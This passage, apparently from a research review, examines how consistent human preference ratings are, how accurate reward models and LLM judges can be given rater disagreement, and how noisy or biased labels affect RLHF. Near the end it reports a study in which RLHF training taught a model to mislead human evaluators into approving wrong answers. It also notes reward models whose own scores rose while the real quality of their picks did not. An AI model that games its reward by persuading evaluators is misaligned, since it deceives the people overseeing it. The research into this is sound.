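A good repeat test starts with a random sample of all pairs, including those the rater originally called a tie. If researchers repeat only pairs with a clear preference, they cannot measure how often a tie becomes a choice. Several people should also judge each repeated pair, so that researchers can compare test-retest and inter-rater agreement on the same material. The memory study could not use several raters per pair because each pair answered one participant's own query.

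Abercrombie and colleagues found two studies that tested the effect of delay. Li and colleagues (2010) repeated judgments about which words correspond in a translation after one week, two weeks and a month, and consistency fell steadily as the delay grew. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017) also found that consistency fell with longer delays, for ratings repeated after a few minutes to a few days.

A longer delay reduces the effect of memory but gives people more time to change their minds. Their circumstances can also change. For example, a question about tomorrow's presentation matters less to the user once the presentation is over. Researchers could repeat some pairs after three days, others after two weeks and others after two months. If agreement falls at first and then levels off, fading memory is the likely cause. If it keeps falling, some people's preferences have probably changed.

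Researchers should not show raters their earlier choices, because raters may defer to them, as translators did when they left planted errors in place. Researchers should also ask raters to judge the two answers again, not to predict their earlier choice.

The memory study does not mention swapping the two answers when users chose again. It did test an LLM judge with the answers in both orders, and the judge picked the same response for 77.7% of pairs. Human raters can also favor an answer because of its position, which makes them look consistent if the order stays the same.

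Suppose a rater always picks the answer on the left for 20% of pairs, and matches their earlier choice on 75% of the rest. Agreement is 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.75 = 80% when the answers stay in their original order, but only 0.80 × 0.75 = 60% when they switch sides. If researchers swap a random half of the repeats, they can subtract one rate from the other to find the 20% of choices that depend on position. The average agreement of 70% is the same as if the rater had tossed a coin on those pairs.

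The rating form should offer a tie on both occasions or on neither. If it offers ties, researchers should report how many raters kept their choice, reversed it, or switched to or from a tie, so that readers can calculate agreement with or without ties.

Two judgments cannot show whether a reversal is a lasting change of mind or random variation, but a third can help. Suppose a rater picks Response 1 with probability p each time, independently of earlier choices. They are as likely to switch from Response 1 to Response 2 as from Response 2 to Response 1, since both sequences have probability p(1 − p). The third choice matches the second with probability 1 − p after a switch to Response 2 and p after a switch to Response 1, so after a reversal it matches half the time on average, whatever the value of p.

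If every reversal were a lasting change, the third choice would always match the second. The share of reversals that are lasting is therefore:

lasting share = 2 × (share of third choices that match the second) − 1

If the third choice matches the second after 75% of reversals, about half of the reversals were lasting changes of mind. This calculation leaves out ties and assumes that people who change their minds then choose consistently. Memory can distort the estimate, because raters may recall their second choice better than their first.

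The test needs many reversals. Even if all 24 mismatches in the memory study were reversals, a third round would have estimated the share of lasting changes with a margin of error of about 40 percentage points. Halving that margin would take about 96 reversals, or 300 repeated pairs at the same rate of mismatch. Researchers should also check the direction of the changes. If most people switch from answers with memory to answers without it, random variation is an unlikely explanation, even if researchers can't be certain that any particular person's preference changed.

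## How accurate a predictor can be when raters disagree

A reward model or LLM judge can match raters more often than raters match each other, though researchers often assume otherwise. The predictor can always pick the more popular response, while each rater sometimes picks the other one. If 80% of raters prefer Response 1, two randomly chosen raters agree 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time, but a predictor that always picks Response 1 matches 80% of raters.

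Agreement between raters limits a predictor's accuracy, but the limit is usually higher than the agreement rate itself. Richie and colleagues demonstrated this by simulation in 2022, as Inoshita (2026) points out in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*.

### From agreement to the noise ceiling

Suppose each rater makes a forced choice, independently of the others, and researchers draw the raters at random from one group. Let p be the share of the group that would choose Response 1 on a given pair. Then:

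a = agreement between two raters = the average of p² + (1 − p)² over all pairs

c = accuracy of the best predictor against one random rater = the average of the larger of p and 1 − p

The second quantity is the noise ceiling. To compare the two, let d be the margin between the two shares, which is 0 for an even split, 0.6 for a split of 80 to 20, and 1 when everyone agrees. The larger share is (1 + d)/2, and p² + (1 − p)² equals (1 + d²)/2. Therefore:

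a = (1 + average of d²) / 2

c = (1 + average of d) / 2

Since d lies between 0 and 1, d² is never larger than d, so a cannot exceed c. The average of d also cannot exceed the square root of the average of d², which is √(2a − 1). This gives the full range:

a ≤ c ≤ (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

A predictor's maximum accuracy equals the agreement rate between raters only if raters are unanimous on some pairs and split evenly on all the others. On the even splits, a predictor matches half the raters whichever output it picks. For a given agreement rate, maximum accuracy is highest if every pair divides raters in the same proportion, because every pair then has a majority choice to predict.

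| Agreement rate | Source | Lowest possible ceiling | Highest possible ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63% | Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers, if treated as one group | 63% | 75.5% |
| 71.4% | Experts comparing research reports | 71.4% | 82.7% |
| 72.6% | InstructGPT's training labelers | 72.6% | 83.6% |
| 81% | MT-Bench experts, first answers, ties dropped | 81% | 89.4% |

The InstructGPT row is approximate because the paper does not explain how it treated ties. If ties count as a third option, the lowest possible ceiling on accuracy is still the agreement rate, a, but the highest becomes (1 + √(2(3a − 1))) / 3.

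### GPT-4's 85% on MT-Bench

GPT-4 agreed with the MT-Bench experts 85% of the time. The experts agreed with each other 81% of the time, and at that rate a predictor could agree with them up to 89.4% of the time, so GPT-4 didn't need to judge better than the experts to reach 85%. With ties included, GPT-4 agreed with the experts 66% of the time. The experts agreed with each other 63% of the time, for which the three-option formula gives a maximum of 77.8%.

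The 85% and the 81% also come from different sets of comparisons. Zheng and colleagues showed GPT-4 each pair in both orders and counted its verdict as a tie if it changed with the order. The 85% excludes these ties, which are probably most common when two answers are close in quality, so GPT-4 may have been scored on easier pairs than the experts were. A better test would measure how often the experts agree with each other on only the pairs where GPT-4's verdict was consistent.

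If the comparisons had been the same, the 85% would mean that the ceiling was at least 85%, apart from sampling error, because no predictor can beat the ceiling. That would rule out the case where experts are unanimous on most pairs and split evenly on the rest.

### Whether 71.4% is an upper bound for research reports

The ceiling on a predictor's accuracy is at least 71.4%, the figure Lv and colleagues treat as an upper bound. They conclude that their best model, at 65.7%, closed most of the gap to that figure.

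They also scored the model against the majority label of three experts, which is easier to predict than one expert's choice. If a share m of experts prefers one report, the majority of three prefers it with probability m²(3 − 2m). The accuracy ceilings below are for the two extreme cases that fit an agreement rate of 71.4%.

| What the predictor must match | Every pair splits experts 83% to 17% | Experts agree on 43% of pairs and split evenly on the rest |
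|---|---|---|
| One random expert | 82.7% | 71.4% |
| Majority of three experts | 92.1% | 71.4% |
| Majority of five experts | 96.1% | 71.4% |

A larger panel raises the maximum accuracy a predictor can reach only where experts tend to favor one response. If they are evenly split, the majority label is equally likely to go either way, however many people vote.

The model achieved 73% of the possible improvement over chance (50%) if the accuracy ceiling is 71.4%, but only 37% if the ceiling is 92.1%. Lv and colleagues may be right that ambiguous pairs caused most of the remaining errors, but the agreement rate alone is not enough to establish this.

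### Why a fourth rater helps and a third does not

A third forced choice per pair cannot narrow the range, because the agreement rate, a, already determines the share of unanimous pairs, which is (3a − 1)/2. For the research reports, this is 57.1%. Lv and colleagues found a slightly higher share, 57.8%, which may mean that some pairs had more than three raters.

A fourth rater adds information because four people can split two against two. The expected splits differ clearly between the two extreme cases:

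| Split among four experts | Every pair splits experts 83% to 17% | Experts agree on 43% of pairs and split evenly on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| All four agree | 47% | 50% |
| Three to one | 41% | 29% |
| Two to two | 12% | 21% |

The share of even splits is the most useful of these figures. If it were 17%, the ceiling for matching one random expert would be between about 75% and 80%, rather than between 71.4% and 82.7%. Researchers could roughly estimate this share by collecting a fourth judgment on a random sample of pairs.

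Averaging the share of raters in the majority on each pair overestimates the ceiling, because each rater's own vote helps decide which response has the majority. With three raters, that share is 100% on unanimous pairs and 67% on the others, and the average is (1 + a)/2. For the research reports this is 85.7%, which is higher than the ceiling can be.

Inoshita estimated the highest accuracy a model could reach in labeling the emotions in short texts, using data with an average of 3.4 raters per text. For a version with seven categories, this ceiling ranged from 61% to 74%, depending on the statistical method. The estimated share of a classifier's errors that no model could avoid also varied by method, from 38% to an impossible value above 100%. After allowing for these differences and for careless labeling, Inoshita concluded only that at least about 33% of the errors were unavoidable.

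Inoshita also recommends using some raters to estimate the ceiling and others to score the model. If the same ratings serve both purposes, chance patterns in them can make a model appear to outperform people.

### Anthropic's reward models

Bai and colleagues tested their final reward model on three sets of comparisons between responses from successively better systems. It picked the crowdworker's choice 74%, 70% and 67% of the time. All three rates fall between the 63% agreement between researchers and crowdworkers and 75.5%, the highest accuracy a predictor could reach if raters within a single group agreed 63% of the time.

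However, the 63% is the agreement rate between two different groups, so it does not set an upper limit on how well a model can predict crowdworkers. If crowdworkers were unanimous on every pair, a model could predict them perfectly, even if researchers disagreed with them 37% of the time. A model that always picked the response most crowdworkers preferred would match individual crowdworkers at least as often as researchers do, so the upper limit could be anywhere from 63% to 100%.

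Bai and colleagues explain the fall from 74% to 67% by noting that good responses are harder to tell apart. That could make the model less accurate, the crowdworkers less consistent, or both. Agreement between crowdworkers on each of the three sets would help separate these explanations, but the paper does not report it.

The researchers also checked calibration, meaning whether a model's predicted probabilities matched how often its predictions were correct. Models trained only on helpfulness data were very well calibrated, but a model can be well calibrated without reaching the accuracy ceiling. For example, if raters choose the longer response 60% of the time, a model that always gives the longer response a 60% probability is perfectly calibrated. A model that also used the content of the responses could be much more accurate.

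### The ceiling for predicting one person

The same formula applies to one person's repeated choices, where p is now the probability that this person picks Response 1. In the three-day test, chatbot users preferred the same answer again 68% of the time. If their repeated choices were independent, the best possible model of each user's tastes would predict a single choice with 68% to 80% accuracy.

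Sampling error widens this range. The 95% confidence interval for the repeat rate was 57% to 77%, so the ceiling could be from 57% to 87%. Ties on the second occasion and raters' memory of their first choice add more uncertainty.

On SciArena, different experts agreed on 82% of comparisons, so a model that makes the same prediction for every expert could match at most about 90% of their choices. Experts repeated their own earlier choices 94% of the time, so a model fitted perfectly to each expert could match at least 94%. Adapting to individual experts could therefore improve accuracy by at least four percentage points, assuming the experts' memory of their earlier choices did not inflate the 94%.

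### Giving judges and people the same target

Many studies measure how well an LLM judge agrees with a majority label or mean score, then compare the result with agreement between two individual people. This comparison favors the judge, even if the judge is no better than an ordinary rater.

Suppose raters split 80% to 20% on every pair. Two raters then agree 68% of the time. Suppose another ordinary rater takes the judge's place and is scored against the majority vote of three others. The majority picks the more popular response 89.6% of the time, so the new rater matches it 0.8 × 0.896 + 0.2 × 0.104 = 74% of the time. The new rater seems to outperform the others by six percentage points, although they are all equally good.

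Mean scores have the same effect on correlations. If each score is the response's true average plus independent error, and two raters' scores correlate at r, the highest correlation that any predictor can reach is:

with one rater: √r

with the mean of k raters: √(kr / (1 + (k − 1)r))

*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. Three people and five LLM judges scored each answer. For task quality, which measures whether an answer meets checkable requirements, two people's scores correlated at 0.474. A judge's scores correlated at 0.418 with one person's scores and at 0.519 with the mean of all three people's. The difference between 0.519 and 0.474 doesn't show that the judges outperformed people, because only the 0.519 was measured against an average of several people's scores.

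The formulas above explain the increase. They give a maximum correlation of 0.69 with one person and 0.85 with the mean of three, and the judges reached about 61% of the maximum in both cases.

To make the comparison fair, Mukherjee and colleagues held out one person and compared that person and each judge with the mean rating of the other two people. On task quality, their results correspond to correlations of about 0.55 for the held-out person, 0.49 for the average judge, and 0.57 for the best judge. The best judge therefore agreed with the other raters about as well as a person did.

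The judges did worse on two other questions. The correlations below are all between individual people or judges.

| What they scored | Two people | One judge and one person | Two judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.474 | 0.418 | 0.530 |
| Whether the language is acceptable | 0.357 | 0.207 | 0.356 |
| Hallucinations (invented content) | 0.364 | 0.239 | 0.349 |

On the last two questions, judges agreed with each other about as much as people did, but their agreement with people was only 58% and 66% of that level. Mukherjee and colleagues infer that the judges share a standard that people do not use. Averaging the scores of several judges brought the result closer to this shared standard, not to people's.

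The researchers class both questions as subjective. That is debatable for hallucinations, since whether an answer contains invented facts usually has a correct answer. Some of the human disagreement may come from raters who did not check the facts, in which case a judge could differ from people because it was right.

### Items that divide people

A judge can also seem better than people when researchers look only at items on which people disagreed. On pairs where two raters made opposite forced choices, the raters agree with each other 0% of the time. Any third judge, whether a careful expert, a language model or a coin flip, must match exactly one of them on each pair, so its agreement averaged across the two raters is 50%. The gap between 50% and 0% comes only from how researchers selected the pairs.

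*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) looked for this effect in three sets of human ratings from software engineering. The ratings covered code summaries, commit messages (programmers' short notes describing a change) and code readability. Raters scored each item on its own, and the commit messages were written by people, but the statistical problem is the same as for chatbot answers.

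The researchers sorted the items by how much people agreed, then compared the original studies' best LLM judges with people in each group. Six people had scored how well 400 commit messages explained the reason for a change, on a scale from 0 to 4. On half of the messages, their scores were at least two points apart. For those 200 messages, Krippendorff's alpha was:

| Comparison | Alpha |
|---|---|
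| Individual raters with each other | 0.40 |
| One rater with the median of the other five | 0.57 |
| GPT-4 with the median of all six | 0.63 |

GPT-4's lead over people shrank from 0.24 to 0.06 when people were also scored against a median, and the remaining gap could be due to chance. The researchers then used three of the six raters to find the divisive messages and the other three to assess GPT-4 and the held-out raters. This removed the selection effect, and GPT-4's lead fell to 0.03.

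For code summaries, using a fair target did not remove the advantage a judge gains when summaries are selected for rater disagreement. On summaries where all three raters gave different scores for content, GPT-4 Turbo led a held-out rater by 0.43. He et al. then used one of the human raters as the judge on summaries where the other two disagreed. The human judge led by 0.48 for summaries of Java code and 0.39 for Python, while GPT-4 Turbo led by 0.26 and 0.30 on the same summaries. The human judge therefore gained at least as much from the selection as GPT-4 Turbo did.

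Across all the items, the original judges scored below a held-out rater in all nine comparisons, by 0.03 to 0.30, although the gap for readability could be due to chance. Three newer models, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, did not consistently improve on the original judges. But that comparison favors the original judges, because the original studies picked each one for doing best on the same data, and the newer models used its prompt.

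He and colleagues also propose a single score, Human-Ceiling Agreement, which gives more weight to items on which people agree. For each item, they calculate the average distance between two people's scores (H), between the judge's score and a person's (J), and between a random score and a person's (R). The weight w is R − H, or zero if that is negative. Then:

Human-Ceiling Agreement = sum of w × (R − J) / sum of w × (R − H)

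If three people all give an item 5 on a five-point scale and random scores are spread evenly, R is 2, H is 0 and the weight is 2. If they give 1, 3 and 5, their scores are further from each other on average than from a random score, so the item's weight is 0.

A score of 0 means the judge does no better than random rating, and 1 means it is as close to people as they are to each other. The score can exceed 1 because a judge that always gives a typical rating can be closer to people than they are to one another, for the same reason that a predictor can exceed the agreement rate. One system of several cooperating AI agents scored 1.13 on code readability. The researchers warn that a score above 1 need not mean better judgment.

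### The alternative annotator test

Holding out a rater shows how a judge compares with people, but researchers still have to decide whether the judge is good enough to replace them. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a statistical test for this decision. It needs at least three raters and usually 50 to 100 items, and works as follows:

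1. Hold out one rater. For each item, calculate the share of the other raters who gave the same label as the LLM, and the share who gave the same label as the held-out rater.
2. Calculate how often the LLM does at least as well as the held-out rater, and how often the rater does at least as well as the LLM. An equal result counts for both.
3. Subtract an allowance, ε, from the rater's rate, because an LLM is cheaper. The LLM beats this rater if its own rate is significantly higher than the reduced one.
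4. Repeat this for every rater, with a correction for running several tests. The LLM passes if it beats at least half of them.

For numerical scores, the first step uses the distance from the other raters' scores instead.

The allowance has a large effect on the result. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.2 for experts, with larger values for raters who cost more. Suppose an expert is closer to the other experts than the LLM is on 30% of items, the LLM is closer on 15%, and they are level on the rest. Counting ties for both, the expert's rate is 85% and the LLM's is 70%. An allowance of 0.2 lowers the rate the LLM has to exceed to 65%, so it can still beat this expert if there are enough items. An LLM can therefore pass because it is good enough for its price, even if it is less accurate than a person. In the researchers' experiments, nearly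 every model passed on nearly every dataset when the allowance was above 0.3, and nearly every model failed when it was below 0.05.

The researchers tested six models from 2024 on ten datasets. At least one model passed the test on eight of the datasets, but none passed on a set of 120 MT-Bench comparisons. The best model, GPT-4o, matched the majority label on 68% of those comparisons, while two experts matched each other on 66%. GPT-4o's figure is slightly higher, but the two are not directly comparable because they measure agreement with different targets, and GPT-4o did not beat any of the three experts in the test. The MT-Bench result is imprecise because most comparisons had only two experts, so holding one out left a single expert's label as the target.

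A model can also pass without telling good responses from bad ones when most of the labels are the same, just as always voting for GPT-4-Turbo on Chatbot Arena often matches people's votes. In a dataset of news summaries, people gave 89% the top score for factual consistency. Mistral 7B, a small model, passed on this question because its scores were similarly skewed. The larger models gave the top score only about 30% of the time, and failed. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving more weight to items with rare labels.

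Calderon and colleagues prove that the ideal judge under their test always gives the majority label, or the mean if the labels are scores. This judge does at least as well as every rater on every item. But it never gives a minority label, so the test is unsuitable for checking whether a judge represents the range of raters' opinions.

*AltRA-Test* (2026), a later version, suits projects where different people rate different items. It mixes an LLM's labels with people's and tests whether agreement within the mixed panel is lower than agreement among people alone by more than a set margin. About 100 items are often enough. The test has variants for groups of raters with different perspectives.

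The paper recommends reporting the test's result together with the agreement among people. If people hardly agree at all, an LLM can agree with them as much as they agree with each other without its labels containing any useful information. The test also cannot detect mistakes that the LLM shares with the raters, such as preferring a confident answer that is false.

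## When ratings can be treated as ground truth about quality

Ground truth is a label that researchers accept as correct and measure other things against. They use preference judgments this way to label one item, to rank two models, and to record what one user wants. Ratings that are good enough for one of these purposes can be inadequate for another, because inconsistency affects each one differently.

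### Labeling one item

If 70% of people prefer Response 1 to Response 2, a randomly chosen rater has a 70% chance of picking Response 1. A majority label from several raters is more reliable, but the improvement depends on how divided people are.

| Share who prefer Response 1 | One rating | Majority of three | Majority of five | Majority of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 55% | 57.5% | 59.3% | 69% |
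| 70% | 70% | 78.4% | 83.7% | 98% |
| 90% | 90% | 97.2% | 99.1% | nearly 100% |

If 70% of people prefer one of two responses, a majority vote of 15 raters has a 95% chance of picking that response. If only 55% prefer it, reaching the same 95% chance takes about 270 raters. A wrong label matters less in the second case, though, because 45% of people prefer the response it marks as better.

The majority label identifies the more popular response, which is the better one only if most raters can recognize quality. When most raters miss an error, adding raters makes the wrong label more likely. Suppose 40% of raters notice a false statement and prefer the accurate response, while the rest prefer the response with the false statement. The majority vote then picks the accurate response 32% of the time with five raters and only 15% of the time with 25.

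*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2026) found that even five to ten ratings per item can be too few to show that one model matches human scores better than another. The researchers fitted a simulator to real datasets, including one in which five people rated each tweet for offensiveness. One simulated model drew its scores from the same distribution as people, and the other did the same but with some added error. The first was better by design, so a good test should detect the difference. With 1,000 items, the test needed at least 25 ratings per item when the researchers measured the average distance between a model's mean score and people's mean score.

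If individual ratings of an item have a standard deviation of one point, the standard error of their mean is 0.45 points with five ratings and 0.20 points with 25. When the target is that uncertain, it is hard to tell which of two models is closer to it if their errors differ by only 0.1 points.

The figure of 25 is not a general requirement, because it depends on how different the two models are and on the measure used to compare them. When Homan and colleagues counted the items on which each model came closer to people's scores, adding items helped more than adding ratings per item. The simulation also treated ratings as independent from item to item, although a strict rater is usually strict throughout.

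### Ranking two models

Win rates also benefit more from extra items. Let p be the share of people who would choose the first model's response on a given item. If N items each get K ratings, then:

variance of the win rate = (variance of p between items) / N + (average of p(1 − p)) / (N × K)

With a fixed total of N × K ratings, the second term stays the same, and the first term is smallest when every item gets one rating. For example, suppose p is 80% on half the items and 40% on the other half, so the true win rate is 60%. With 1,000 ratings, the margin of error is 3.0 points for one rating on each of 1,000 items, 3.9 points for five on each of 200, and 6.8 points for 25 on each of 40. In 2020, OpenAI usually collected one judgment per comparison, which was efficient as long as new items were cheap, although agreement can't be measured from single judgments.

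Like the random votes on Chatbot Arena, random errors cancel out in the ranking but pull win rates toward 50%. If a model deserves to win 60% of votes and 20% of votes flip at random, it wins 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 56%. With a flip rate of e:

observed win rate = e + (1 − 2e) × true win rate

The better model stays ahead as long as e is below 50%, and researchers who know e can solve for the true rate. But establishing a 6-point lead over an even split takes about 2.8 times as many votes as establishing a 10-point lead.

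Rating errors do not average out when they consistently favor one model. Suppose 60% of voters would choose the stronger model, but the weaker model writes longer answers. If 20% of the stronger model's voters switch because of length and nobody switches the other way, the stronger model's win rate falls to 0.6 × 0.8 = 48%, and it loses. Collecting more votes would make the 48% estimate more precise without correcting the bias.

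### Confidence, length and missed errors

Raters make systematic errors. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), crowdworkers marked ten kinds of error in model outputs, while a different group scored the same outputs for overall quality. Unjustified refusals lowered the quality score most, and factual errors lowered it much less.

In a second experiment, hidden instructions made the models sound either assertive or cautious, and the researchers themselves carefully checked a sample of the outputs. Crowdworkers underestimated the rate of factual errors, especially in assertive answers. There was little sign of this problem in the agreement scores, since crowdworkers in the first experiment had agreed fairly well about which outputs contained factual errors (Gwet's AC1 of 0.64).

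Assertiveness correlated at 0.68 with quality scores, though good answers may sound more assertive. Raters' overall impressions of an answer also seem to affect their specific judgments about it. When Hosking and colleagues showed an answer next to the wrong prompt, crowdworkers marked more factual errors in it, although the wrong prompt cannot make a statement false.

Planting errors gives a more direct test, because researchers then know which answer is worse. Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, generated two long factual answers to each question and added mistakes to one. Three people judged the pairs. They declared a tie in 18% of judgments, chose the answer without planted mistakes in about 63% (76.8% of non-ties), and chose the one with planted mistakes in about 19%. Some of that 19% may be defensible,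 because a model wrote both answers and the one without planted mistakes could contain mistakes of its own.

If these raters' errors were independent and equally likely on every pair, a majority of three would choose correctly 86% of the time when nobody declared a tie. The real figure is probably lower, because people who judge by writing style tend to miss the same mistakes. Checking facts can help. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, identified the more accurate answer 63% of the time with a simple prompt and 81% when it could also search the web, though a more detailed prompt without search raised this to 78%.

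Citations can mislead voters in a similar way. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) analyzed more than 12,000 votes on answers from models that search the web, using a Bradley–Terry model to estimate which features of the answers were associated with winning. The coefficient was 0.285 for citations that supported the attached claim and 0.273 for irrelevant citations. In an otherwise even contest, a one-unit normalized difference in either feature would give a win rate of about 57%. Users apparently rewarded the presence of citations without checking them.

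Length is harder to interpret, because a longer answer may contain more useful information. The length coefficient was 0.334 on Search Arena. Zhao and colleagues compare a coefficient of 0.25 on Chatbot Arena with 0.141 among the researchers who voted on SciArena, and take the lower figure as a sign that SciArena's voters are less biased.

Even the 0.141 may not be a bias. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed 12,249 SciArena votes, adjusting for which models wrote the answers, how much unique content each answer contained, and what it cited. After these adjustments, an answer one standard deviation longer was 1.2 points less likely to win, which is indistinguishable from no effect. These voters preferred more varied sources but fewer citations, whereas Search Arena's users preferred more citations. SciArena's expert voters may therefore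 be harder to impress than Search Arena's casual users, although the two sites also attract different questions.

These correlations come from votes on unedited answers. To isolate a bias, researchers need to change the style and keep the content the same. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tried to do this in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. They used a language model to rewrite answers with more of one feature, such as length, list formatting or flattery, and collected three human judgments on each of 100 pairs per feature. People chose the more flattering version only about half the time, while LLM judges chose it 75% to 85% of the time, so human raters don't share every bias of the models that replace them.

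### Recording what one user wants

A vote can accurately record one user's preference even if most people would choose differently. Miroyan and colleagues point out that only the person who wrote a prompt knows the intent behind it, so they treat a vote as that person's preference and not as the correct answer. Three experts agreed with users on 68% of 100 sampled votes, excluding ties, but users did not necessarily choose wrongly in the other 32%.

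Only repeat judgments from the same user can make this kind of record more reliable. If users pick their usual favorite 80% of the time, which would fit the three-day test, taking the majority of three separate choices would identify that favorite 90% of the time. Few users would judge the same answers three times, so developers have to look for patterns across a user's choices on different pairs instead.

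A user can also be satisfied with an answer they would reject if they knew more. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people rated a model's answers higher when it added an explanation, whether or not the answers were right. When an answer was wrong, the explanation made them less likely to give the right answer themselves. A high rating in such a case accurately records the user's satisfaction, but the user presumably wanted a correct answer.

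### How many wrong labels a reward model tolerates

Reward models tolerate many random errors in their training data. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) swapped the chosen and rejected responses in a random share of training pairs. With 30% of pairs swapped, models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy, depending on the dataset and the model. They conclude that performance does not drop much until 30% to 40% of labels are wrong.

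Reporting accuracy as a share of a model's best accuracy makes the models look more robust than they are, because guessing already gives 50% accuracy. If a model's best accuracy is 70%, keeping 90% of it means scoring 63%, which is a loss of about a third of its advantage over guessing. Keeping 79% means scoring 55%, a loss of almost three quarters. The 79% figure came from a Llama 2 model trained on Anthropic's data.

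The formula for win rates shows why flipped labels reduce a reward model's confidence more than its accuracy. When 30% of labels are flipped, a response that 90% of raters prefer still wins 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 66% of the time. A model with enough data will still rank the pair correctly, but the best-fitting gap between the two rewards shrinks from 2.2 to 0.7. Shen and colleagues saw the same pattern, with predicted probabilities moving toward 50% as they flipped more labels.

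In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained two small reward models on Anthropic's data with up to half of the labels flipped. Flipping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. However, the average gap between the rewards for chosen and rejected responses halved when 16% of the labels were flipped for one model and 33% for the other.

Wu then used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts. He scored the picks with a reward model trained on the original labels. The more labels he had flipped, the less the picks improved on a random response, and with half flipped, they did not improve at all. But each model's own scores kept rising as it chose from more responses, so a developer who looked only at those scores would have thought the picks were steadily improving.

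### Why random flips differ from real disagreement

In these experiments, the "clean" labels already contain errors. If 17% of them are wrong and the researcher flips 30% at random, about 37% end up wrong. The experiments therefore measure tolerance to noise added to the raters' own errors.

Real errors can also depend on the content of the responses. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) compares flipping preference labels at random with flipping them to favor shorter responses. It uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preference judgments without a separate reward model. When at least 20% of labels were flipped to favor shorter responses, a version of DPO built to withstand noise did worse than ordinary DPO.

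Raters also disagree more when two responses are close in quality. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) simulates this by flipping preference labels more often on pairs with similar rewards. These flips should do little harm, because the original labels on those pairs were partly guesses.

Wu found the opposite. Flipping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest reward gaps nearly destroyed the reward model's signal, while flipping the 30% with the largest gaps left much of it intact. But Wu reversed every preference in each group, whereas raters of a close pair would choose each response about half the time. The result therefore does not show how much harm ordinary disagreement does.

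Finally, the test labels usually come from the same kind of raters as the training labels, so a reward model scores higher on the test if it learns the raters' biases. Training can also exaggerate a bias. In training data that Bharadwaj and colleagues examined, people chose the response with a list 65.5% of the time when the other response had none. Reward models trained on the full dataset chose the list version of a rewritten answer 89.5% of the time. An accurate predictor should partly behave this way, since always picking the more popular style maximizes its score. But a language model trained on such rewards will learn to use lists nearly everywhere, although people chose the response without a list about a third of the time.

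Bias is more serious when it affects judgments of truth. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports that training on an imperfect reward taught a model to persuade human evaluators even when it was wrong. When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, the model became more accurate, but human approval rose only slightly or fell.

### Disagreement as error

Developers who filter out raters, take majority labels or correct labels assume that disagreement is mostly error. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) make the strongest case for this view in *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality*. They trained ten reward models on Anthropic's preference data. For about 25% of pairs, the models' average reward was higher for the response that the rater had rejected. In one such pair, a user asked how to study efficiently, and the rater chose "That's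 a tough one" over a paragraph of sensible advice. That choice is hard to explain as a difference in taste.

A reward model trained only on the 20% of pairs with the smallest gaps did worse than chance on other data. A model trained on the next 20% learned almost nothing. Wang and colleagues recommend reversing or softening suspect labels instead of discarding the pairs, so that the model can still learn from them.

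However, the sorting procedure would produce much the same result if the labels were honest minority preferences. If 75% of people prefer the popular response on every pair, 25% of single labels will go against it. A model trained on only those labels will learn to predict the unpopular choice, so it will score below chance. GPT-4 also disagreed with most of the suspect labels, but it may share the majority's taste.

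If errors really are random, developers can correct for them without identifying any individual mistake. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a version of DPO that does this. The loss is the number that training tries to minimize, and ε is the share of labels that are wrong:

corrected loss = [(1 − ε) × loss with the given label − ε × loss with the label reversed] / (1 − 2ε)

On average, the corrected loss equals the loss on error-free labels. The guide suggests that the labeling error rate, ε, is usually between 5% and 20%. If raters disagreed only because of random errors, equally likely on every pair, two raters would agree with probability 1 − 2ε(1 − ε). The 72% agreement among OpenAI's summary labelers would then imply an ε of 17%, and the 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers would imply 24%. If some of the disagreement reflects differences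 in taste, these estimates are too high, and the correction treats minority preferences as mistakes.

### Disagreement as difference between people

Keeping every rating makes sense if people want different things. In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) argue that disagreement should count as noise when a task has one observable answer, such as how often a name appears in a document, but is informative when the answer depends on personal beliefs, such as whether language is sexist. They describe a study of television violence whose strict coding rules produced high agreement but put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, a result few viewers would accept.

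The best evidence in preference data that raters differ in stable ways comes from SciArena, where experts agreed with their own earlier judgments much more often than with each other's. A majority label would erase these differences. Developers who want to use them need to record who gave each rating, because a 70 to 30 split alone does not show whether the same people are in the minority each time.

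Kraus and Kroll also reject the extreme view that every rating in a subjective task is equally valid, because some ratings are always careless. Their distinction between tasks is hard to apply to chatbot answers because one judgment often combines both types of task, as with the two answers about linear graphs.

### Disagreement as absence of a preference

Keeping only strong preferences makes sense if many ratings express no preference at all, as Ghafouri and colleagues argue. Wu's experiment with 50 people supports this argument. Each person chose between two AI responses and then had to explain the choice. On some trials, the page showed the rejected response labeled as their choice. Participants failed to report the swap 91% of the time, and many praised the response they had rejected.

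Someone can have a real preference and still forget which of two unfamiliar texts they chose, particularly when they see only one text again. Some participants gave reasons that matched their original choice, and 40% showed some awareness of the swaps. A fairer test would show participants both responses again and ask them to make a new choice.

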